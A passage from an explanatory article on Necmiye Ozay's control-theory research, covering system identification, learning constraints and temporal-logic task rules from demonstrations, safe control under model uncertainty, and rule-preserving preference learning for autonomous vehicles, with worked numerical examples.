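The assumptions exclude some of the machines for which safety matters most. *Non-asymptotic Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems Using Multiple Trajectories* (2020) points out that single-run bounds of this kind require strict stability and grow with 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the factor by which the machine's slowest-fading motion shrinks at each step. Increasing ρ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises 1/(1 − ρ) from 10 to 100, and the bounds do not cover a drone that topples without active control. Repeated short runs can avoid the problem if the machine can be restarted.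 Stronger random inputs reduce the error but make the experiment itself less safe, because they push the machine closer to its limits.

Ozay planned to close the lecture with open problems, but the abstract doesn't name them. The 2018 paper lists three directions: designing controllers directly from the estimated impulse response, analyzing noise-reduction methods that work better than Ho-Kalman in practice, and using what engineers already know about the matrices.

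### Working out rules from demonstrations

Robots also need to learn what they must avoid. Listing every rule by hand is impractical, so the second half of the lecture covers how to infer the rules from a few demonstrations by someone who already follows them. Inverse optimal control, an older technique, uses demonstrations to infer what a person is trying to minimize. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that this objective is known and infer the constraints.

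If a demonstrator who wants the shortest path walks 12 m to a door when a straight path of 10 m exists, at least one point on the straight path must be forbidden. Dividing that path into ten cells helps locate the forbidden point. The demonstrator used the first and last cells, so it must be in cells 2 to 9. If two other demonstrations pass safely through cells 2 to 4 and cells 6 to 9, cell 5 must be forbidden.

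Chou and colleagues turn this reasoning into an integer program. Each cell gets the value 0 if it is safe and 1 if it is unsafe. The values along every demonstration must add up to 0, and those along every lower-cost path must add up to at least 1. The machine must be able to follow these lower-cost paths, since a shortcut that requires a car to turn on the spot is not evidence of an obstacle. The algorithm finds them by randomly sampling trajectories that have a lower cost than the demonstration and stay within the known limits.

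If the assumptions hold and the grid is fine enough, the result is a set of cells that are certainly unsafe. Other cells remain undecided because no demonstration has crossed them and no shortcut has shown them to be unsafe. An obstacle far from every shortcut, for example, doesn't affect the demonstrations, so it can't be inferred from them. A robot that avoids only the proven obstacles could therefore hit one in an undecided cell, while a robot that also avoids every undecided cell is safe but may be unable to go anywhere new.

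Using local optimality avoids the planning problem of finding lower-cost paths. A path is locally optimal if no small permitted change would lower its cost. Suppose someone wants to place a cup at position 10 on a shelf, with a cost of (x − 10)², but puts it at 7. The slope of the cost at 7 is 2(7 − 10) = −6, so moving the cup further along would still reduce the cost. If 7 is locally optimal, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard equations for an optimum under constraints, require a limit to balance this slope, so −6 + λ = 0. The multiplier λ measures how much of the slope the limit offsets, and it can be positive only where the solution touches the limit. Since λ = 6, there must be a limit at 7.

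The same equations hold at every point on the path, with the obstacle's position and size as unknowns. A solver can look for values that satisfy them all without searching for any shortcuts. The assumption about the demonstrator is also weaker. Someone who walks around the left side of a table when the right side is shorter may still have found a locally optimal path. Reasoning from shorter paths would lead to the wrong conclusion that something on the right is forbidden.

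*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) extended the method to constraints described by a few parameters. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) then addressed locally optimal demonstrations and costs that the learner does not know exactly. According to the lecture's abstract, experiments on several robotics problems showed local optimality to be "a very strong prior". A strong prior reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but when it is wrong, the learner makes confident mistakes.

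A careless demonstrator may take a 12 m path when the 10 m path is safe, and the learner then infers an obstacle that isn't there. Chou and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a demonstration's cost, here its length, is at most 1 + δ times the optimum. If δ is 0.1, the best safe path is at least 12/1.1 = 10.9 m long, so the 10 m path must still contain a forbidden point. If δ is 0.25, the best safe path could be as short as 9.6 m, so the 10 m path might not contain one. The conclusion holds only if δ is less than 0.2. A falsely inferred obstacle is mostly an inconvenience. A demonstrator who breaks a rule does more damage, because the learner records the forbidden cell as safe.

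### Acting before the model is known

In a workshop talk, "Safe reachability for unknown systems with bilinear optimization", Ozay presented work with Kwesi Rutledge on controlling a machine that has to act while it is still learning. The controller starts with a finite list of possible models, such as one for normal operation and one for each known failure, and must get the machine safely to a target whichever model is true.

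A hypothetical cart starts at position 0 and has two steps to reach a target zone between 9 and 10 m, with a wall at 10 m. A command of u moves it u meters if its motor works at full strength and u/2 meters if it works at half strength, and disturbances shift it by up to 0.1 m per step. No fixed pair of commands works for both strengths, because the commands would have to add up to between 9 and 10 at full strength and between 18 and 20 at half strength.

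The controller therefore begins with a command that is safe in both cases, such as 5. At full strength the cart ends up between 4.9 and 5.1 m, and at half strength between 2.4 and 2.6 m. These ranges don't overlap, so one measurement rules out one of the models. The controller then aims for 9.5 m with a second command of about 4.5 at full strength or about 14 at half strength.

A smaller first command of 0.2 would also have been safe, but the two ranges would have overlapped and the measurement might not have identified the true model. The designer therefore has to balance identifying the model against making progress toward the target. Ozay and Rutledge's method lets the designer specify this balance and computes a family of controllers that adapts to the data as they arrive. The computation is a bilinear optimization, in which some unknowns multiply each other, and is generally much harder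 to solve than a linear one.

The guarantee covers only the models on the list. If the motor runs at three-quarters strength, the cart lands near 3.75 m, which fits neither model. The controller can detect that something is wrong, but it has no action it can prove safe. An intermittent fault is worse. If the motor runs at half strength for one step and then recovers, the controller has already ruled out full strength, so it sends a command of 14 from 2.5 m and the cart hits the wall. A longer list covers more faults, but the early commands must be safe for more models, and the controller must use the data to distinguish more of them.

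### When learning to control is hard

Sometimes the data are not enough to tell the models apart in time. Ozay discusses such limits in a newer lecture, *Some fundamental limitations of learning for dynamics and control* (2025), which she gave at UC Santa Barbara in February 2025, at UC San Diego in May 2026 and as a conference plenary later that month. One part concerns Koopman embeddings, which represent a nonlinear system as a linear one with more variables. According to the abstract, a new observation about the maps between the two systems reveals potential limits on learning such embeddings from data. The other part explains why it can be hard to learn to stabilize even a linear system.

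*Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) proves that for some classes of linear systems, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In these systems, the inputs drive only a few variables directly and reach the others through long chains. One example uses two systems that differ only in the sign of one coefficient. Stabilizing either one requires knowing the sign, just as a driver must know whether the steering is reversed.

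*On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) relates this difficulty to whether one controller can stabilize several candidate systems. The learner must use the data to identify the real system only if no single controller can stabilize all the candidates, and it must then do so even when the candidates look similar.

Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier (2026), in *Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization*, show that a controller with memory can stabilize a wider range of candidate systems. Consider x⁺ = ax + u, where a is either 1.5 or 4. A controller without memory sets u = kx. To stabilize both systems, it would need 1.5 + k and 4 + k to both lie between −1 and 1, which is impossible because they are 2.5 apart. A controller that also uses the previous state, x₋₁, can stabilize both with u = −2.75x − 0.5x₋₁. In general, using one previous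 state raises the limit on the difference between the two values of a from 2 to 4.

The benefit can be large when systems have many state variables. For one family in the paper, with suitable parameters, no single memoryless controller can stabilize two systems with n state variables if one input coefficient differs between them by more than 1/2ⁿ. With 20 variables, that is about one millionth. If the estimation error after N samples were exactly 1/√N, detecting this difference would take about a trillion samples. A controller with memory can stabilize both systems, so the learner would not need to detect the difference.

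Zeng and colleagues prove that when the magnitude of b is known but its sign is not, no linear controller can stabilize x⁺ = ax + bu for both signs if a is at least 1, however much memory the controller has. The hard example from 2022 has the same obstacle. Such systems need a controller that changes its behavior once the sign can be determined from the data, which can take exponentially many samples.

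Even when a shared controller exists, finding it can be difficult. A standard method looks for a single energy-like function that decreases for every candidate system, and Zeng and colleagues report that adding memory to the controller does not let this method solve more problems. Their own algorithm, which searches by making random changes to the controller, did cover a wider range of systems as they gave the controller more memory. It is still an open question how much memory is needed for a given difference between systems.

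## The 2025 robotics workshop talk on learning rules and preferences from people

Ozay gave an invited talk, "Learning Temporal Logic Constraints from Multi-Modal Human Data", at a 2025 workshop of the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA). The workshop was about "intangible" safety requirements, which people can describe or demonstrate but have not written down as equations. The constraint-learning methods in her 2021 lecture infer where a robot must not go. The 2025 talk addressed two other problems. Many rules concern the order of actions. For example, a robot that makes coffee has to fetch the mug before it goes to the machine. People also differ in how they want a rule followed, as when one passenger likes a car to brake early and another finds this tedious.

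According to the abstract published by ICRA (2025), the first part of the talk covers learning from human demonstrations of a task, and the second covers learning from people's choices between pairs of behaviors. The abstract names no papers, but its description of the first part is nearly the same as the opening of a 2020 paper by Chou, Ozay and Berenson. The second part matches a series of papers by Ruya Karagulle, Ozay and others.

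### A narrow sense of "alignment"

According to the abstract, "alignment with human intent" is crucial for AI-enabled systems in safety-critical uses, as long as it preserves safety. The abstract doesn't define "alignment". In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic with Applications*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) use "align" to mean fitting a system's behavior to human feedback, which can be comparisons, rankings or demonstrations. In this sense, a car is well aligned with a passenger if the scores it gives two rides predict which one the passenger would choose.

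Researchers can measure that, but only for one person, one task, and behaviors that an engineer has already described with a few signals such as speed and position. This doesn't address whether the passenger's wishes are good for anyone else, or the broader question AI safety researchers often have in mind, whether a capable system has acceptable goals at all. In the second part of the talk, safety is also separate from alignment, because an engineer writes the safety rule and the passenger's feedback cannot change it.

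### Learning the steps of a task

Linear temporal logic builds requirements out of basic propositions, such as "the robot is at the mug", that are true or false at each moment. The coffee task can be written as

(¬coffee U mug) ∧ (¬goal U coffee) ∧ ◇goal

where ¬ means "not", U "until", ∧ "and" and ◇ "eventually". The robot must stay away from the coffee machine until it has reached the mug, stay away from the goal until it has reached the machine, and eventually reach the goal. The formula fixes the order but not the route, so it also works in another kitchen once the robot knows where things are.

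Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, learn both the structure of such a formula and the regions in which its propositions hold, for example the edges of a box around the mug. Most earlier methods also needed examples of failure, but asking someone to spill a drink or crash a robot is unsafe. As in their earlier work on constraints, Chou and colleagues instead treat any cheaper path that the demonstrator didn't take as a likely violation of the rule. The algorithm works as follows:

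1. It looks for a formula of the smallest possible size, together with region boundaries, that every demonstration satisfies. The boundaries must also make each demonstration locally optimal, which the algorithm checks with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions.
2. A planner searches for a path that satisfies this candidate formula at a lower cost than the demonstration.
3. If the planner finds one, the candidate is too permissive. The algorithm requires all later candidates to forbid that path and tries again.
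4. If no formula of the current size fits, the algorithm allows a larger one. It stops when the planner can't find a cheaper path for any demonstration.

The formula's structure and the regions' boundaries have to be learned together, because the formula determines which regions matter, and whether a demonstration satisfies it depends on where those regions are.

In a simple corridor, for example, the coffee machine is 3 m to the left of the start, the mug is 1 m to the right and the goal is 3 m to the right. The demonstrator walks 1 m to the mug, 4 m back to the machine and 6 m to the goal, for a total of 11 m. If the candidate is "visit all three in any order", the planner finds a 9 m path, left to the machine and then right past the mug to the goal, so the algorithm rejects the candidate. "Mug before coffee, and visit the goal at some point" fails too, because the robot could go right,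 past the mug to the goal, and then left to the machine, which is also 9 m. With both orderings in the formula, the shortest path is 11 m, and the search ends.

### Why several formulas fit

In a second corridor, the mug, the machine and the goal are 2, 5 and 9 m to the right of the start. The demonstrator walks 9 m in a straight line. The full formula explains this path, but so does "eventually reach the goal", and the algorithm would return the shorter formula. A robot that used that shorter formula in the first corridor would go straight to the goal without any coffee.

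Chou and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns the shortest formula under which every demonstration is optimal. This may not be the formula the demonstrator had in mind, as the second corridor shows. The proof also assumes that the planner finds a better path than the demonstrated one whenever such a path exists. For general nonlinear machines, the planner in the experiments can miss such a path, and the algorithm may then accept a formula that is too weak.

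Demonstrators don't have to be perfect, because the method makes the same allowance δ for extra cost as the earlier constraint-learning work. If someone wanders a little in the first corridor and walks 12 m, any δ from about 0.09 to 0.33 lets the 9 m paths rule out the wrong formulas without letting the 11 m path rule out the true one. A smaller δ makes the algorithm reject the true formula, and a larger one removes the evidence for the ordering.

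In the journal version, *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson give a way to estimate δ from repeated demonstrations. In a simulated test with 25 demonstrations, they obtained 0.008 when the true value was 0.007. They also warn that region boundaries are more sensitive to careless demonstrations than the formula's structure is.

### How many demonstrations the experiments needed

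| Task | Demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot: mug, coffee machine, goal | 1 | Missed that coffee comes before the goal |
| Same task, with a second floor plan | 2 | Correct formula |
| Simulated arm preparing a drink | 2 | Correct formula on the third candidate |
| Simulated quadrotor inspecting a building | 1 | Mistook a place to visit for the building |
| Same quadrotor task | 2 to 4 | Correct structure; with 4, also the exact regions and cost weights |
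| Physical arm delivering groceries | 1 | Correct formula on the 14th candidate |

The point robot's first demonstration had the same weakness as the second corridor, because the shortest route to the goal happened to pass the coffee machine. On the other floor plan, the demonstrator had to double back to the machine, and this extra distance revealed the rule. A demonstration in a new setting can therefore reveal more than repeating one in the old setting.

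The simulated arm had to press a faucet button, grasp a cup and take it to a customer, keeping the cup upright after grasping it. Chou and colleagues used two human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality, which may not have come from two different people, and allowed for costs up to 70 percent above the optimum. Each of the three rounds took 30 minutes. The result correctly left out a hand-off area that both demonstrations crossed, because crossing it had not made the path longer. For the same reason, the algorithm could have missed the area if stopping there had been part of the task.

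In the test with a physical arm, a person demonstrated the task in virtual reality by putting a can of soup in a box, delivering the box upright and then delivering some crackers. The algorithm had 15 propositions to choose from, nine of them about irrelevant objects, and it found the intended formula in five minutes. The physical arm then completed the task with the furniture and objects in different places.

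However, to save time in the search, Chou and colleagues fixed in advance how many of each logical operator the formula could use. They allowed four "and" operators, four of a special operator defined for this task, one ordering operator and one "eventually". The true formula uses all of these except the "eventually". Someone who didn't already know the formula would have had to guess these numbers or try many combinations.

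Other groups are working on the same problem. *ILCL*, a 2025 project at Georgia Tech and South Korea's KAIST, combines reinforcement learning with a genetic algorithm that searches for temporal rules by repeatedly varying and selecting candidate formulas. The researchers transferred the learned rules from simulation to a real peg-insertion task.

### Preferences that can't override the rule

Some drivers would rather roll slowly through a stop sign than stop completely, and a car that learned only from their choices could learn to do the same. To prevent this, *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) lets people's choices affect how the car follows a rule, but not whether it does. Three of the five authors worked at Toyota Research Institute, which funded the study.

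They write the rule in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as speed. Each requirement has a margin, which is positive when a behavior meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't. If a car must stay at least 2 m from a pedestrian and stays 3 m away, the margin is 1. The method multiplies each margin by a positive weight. When requirements are joined by "and", the score is the smallest weighted margin, and when they are joined by "or", it is the largest. Similarly, "always" takes the smallest value over time and "eventually" takes the largest.

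Take a rule with two requirements, one on distance and one on speed, and three possible behaviors:

| Behavior | Margins | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score with weights (4, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 4) | 1 | 2 |
| B | (2, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| C | (−0.5, 5) | −0.5 | −2 |

With equal weights, B ranks above A because its smallest margin is larger than A's. With weights (4, 0.5), A's weighted margins are 4 and 2, and B's are 8 and 1, so A comes first. The score depends on the smallest weighted margin, so the low weight on speed makes speed decide the order of A and B. C gets too close to the pedestrian and comes last under both sets of weights.

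No positive weights could move C up, because multiplying a negative margin by a positive number leaves it negative, and the smallest of several numbers is negative whenever one of them is. The same argument applies to "or" and to the operators over time, so a behavior that breaks the rule can never outscore one that keeps it with a positive margin.

A score of exactly zero doesn't establish whether the behavior follows the rule. This is a problem for stop signs, because even a perfect stop meets the requirement "speed equals zero" with no margin and so can't get a positive score. Karagulle and colleagues replace this requirement with a signal that is plus infinity when the car is stationary and minus infinity otherwise. The other requirements then determine how the legal stops rank.

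A ranking alone doesn't make a car safe, because some behavior ranks first even when all of them break the rule. A controller that uses the scores must also require the score to be positive.

### The driving study

The data are pairs of simulated drives, each labeled with the one the person preferred. The method searches for weights that give the preferred drive the higher score in as many pairs as possible. If someone prefers a rolling stop to a full stop, no weights can fit that answer, so the method fits the other answers. Only the ratios between the top-level weights affect the ranking, so the search can keep all weights between 0 and 1. A simple version draws 1,000 random sets of weights and keeps the best.

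Eight participants aged 25 to 35 compared 50 pairs of drives in each of two scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. Every drive obeyed the rule. Karagulle and colleagues repeatedly learned weights from 35 of the pairs and predicted the choices in the other 15:

| Method | Stop sign | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula, random sampling | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Bradley-Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% |
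| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

The last two are standard methods with no built-in rule. With only eight people, the small differences are weak evidence that the weighted formula predicts choices better, but they suggest that adding the rule reduced accuracy little, if at all. Some participants contradicted themselves when they answered the stop-sign questions a second time, and all the methods predicted those people's choices less accurately.

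The larger difference appeared when Karagulle and colleagues paired legal drives with illegal ones, using one participant's data. The weighted formula chose the legal drive in all 100 pairs, as the proof requires. After training on legal drives only, the Bradley-Terry model did so in 40 percent of pairs and the support vector machine in 31 percent, both worse than chance. Adding 50 of the mixed pairs to the training data raised these rates to 87 and 100 percent on the remaining 50. Ordinary methods can therefore learn from examples to avoid violations, but they offer no guarantee for violations unlike those examples.

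Karagulle and colleagues say that even fifty questions could overwhelm people. *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, 2024) presents an active version that needs fewer.

### Exact weights and Formula 1

Random sampling can miss the best weights, but an exact method is difficult because the unknown weights multiply each other when one requirement is nested inside another. Karagulle and colleagues take logarithms, which turn these products into sums that a standard integer-programming solver can handle. Logarithms need positive numbers, so the method first removes the parts of a formula whose sign differs from that of the total score. For behavior C, it drops the margin of 5, which could never be the smallest. The remaining numbers are all negative, so the method uses their absolute values.

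In a robot navigation test, reversing one of five answers changed the path the robot planned. The researchers also learned weights from three Formula 1 races at Monza and used them to rank the drivers in the 2025 race. Among cars that finished, the exact method put 85.0 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with an average of 84.8 percent for random sampling. With retired cars and non-starters included, the figures were 81.1 and 76.6 percent. The solver stopped after four hours, so even the exact method's weights may not be the best. Among finishers, the learned weights made starting position the most important factor, but the paper doesn't compare the method with simply ranking drivers by where they started. Karagulle's project page, *Safe Preference Learning*, lists the paper for the 2026 American Control Conference.

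Adjusting the weights can't capture every preference. If one behavior has margins (1, 1) and another has (2, 2), the second scores higher under any positive weights. To rank the first higher for a passenger who prefers it, perhaps because it is quicker, the formula would need another requirement on which the first does better. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (2026), judging by its title, examines what weighted formulas of this kind can express.

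### If the rule is wrong

The proof covers the rule as the engineer wrote it, including any mistakes. The stop-sign formula in the driving study contains only the car's position and speed, so a car can satisfy it, and even rank first, while braking so hard that the driver behind runs into it. Preference data cannot reveal this omission as a safety problem, because the method treats every behavior that satisfies the formula as safe.

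Writing even a short formula correctly takes care. As printed, the rule requires the car to stop where x ≥ x_stop. If x increases as the car moves forward, as it does in the paper's pedestrian rule, the car must stop at or beyond the sign, but the text requires it to stop before the sign. A misprint or a different choice of coordinates could explain the mismatch. The proof about positive weights would hold even if the rule were written backwards.

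Learning the rule from demonstrations wouldn't remove the problem. The point robot's first formula lacked an ordering the task required, so going to the goal before the coffee machine would have been acceptable under a ranking based on that formula. More data can reduce such errors. *Learning Temporal Logic Predicates from Data with Statistical Guarantees* (Soroka, 2025) presents a method for learning formulas that correctly describe future trajectories, with a statistical guarantee that holds for a finite sample. But a correct description of how people drive may include speeding, so someone still has to decide whether that description should be the rule.

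Ozay's abstract refers to "a given safety specification", which leaves someone else to choose the rule. The 2025 paper's reason for keeping that decision away from the user is that people can't always judge what is safe, and assuming that they prefer safe behavior could be fatal. Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an expert to write the formula, but argue that people can interpret the result. An engineer can read the stop-sign formula and see that it doesn't mention the car behind, which would be much harder to discover in a neural network.

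Chou and colleagues point out that a user of the demonstration method can also check which alternatives the algorithm ruled out by looking at the rejected formulas and the more efficient paths those formulas allowed. The user would still need to see what the accepted formula permits, for example by watching the robot use it in a kitchen with a different layout.

For future work, Karagulle and colleagues suggest having large language models translate plain sentences into temporal logic. That would let more people write rules, but a mistranslated rule would receive the same guarantee as a correct one, so an expert would still have to check the formula.
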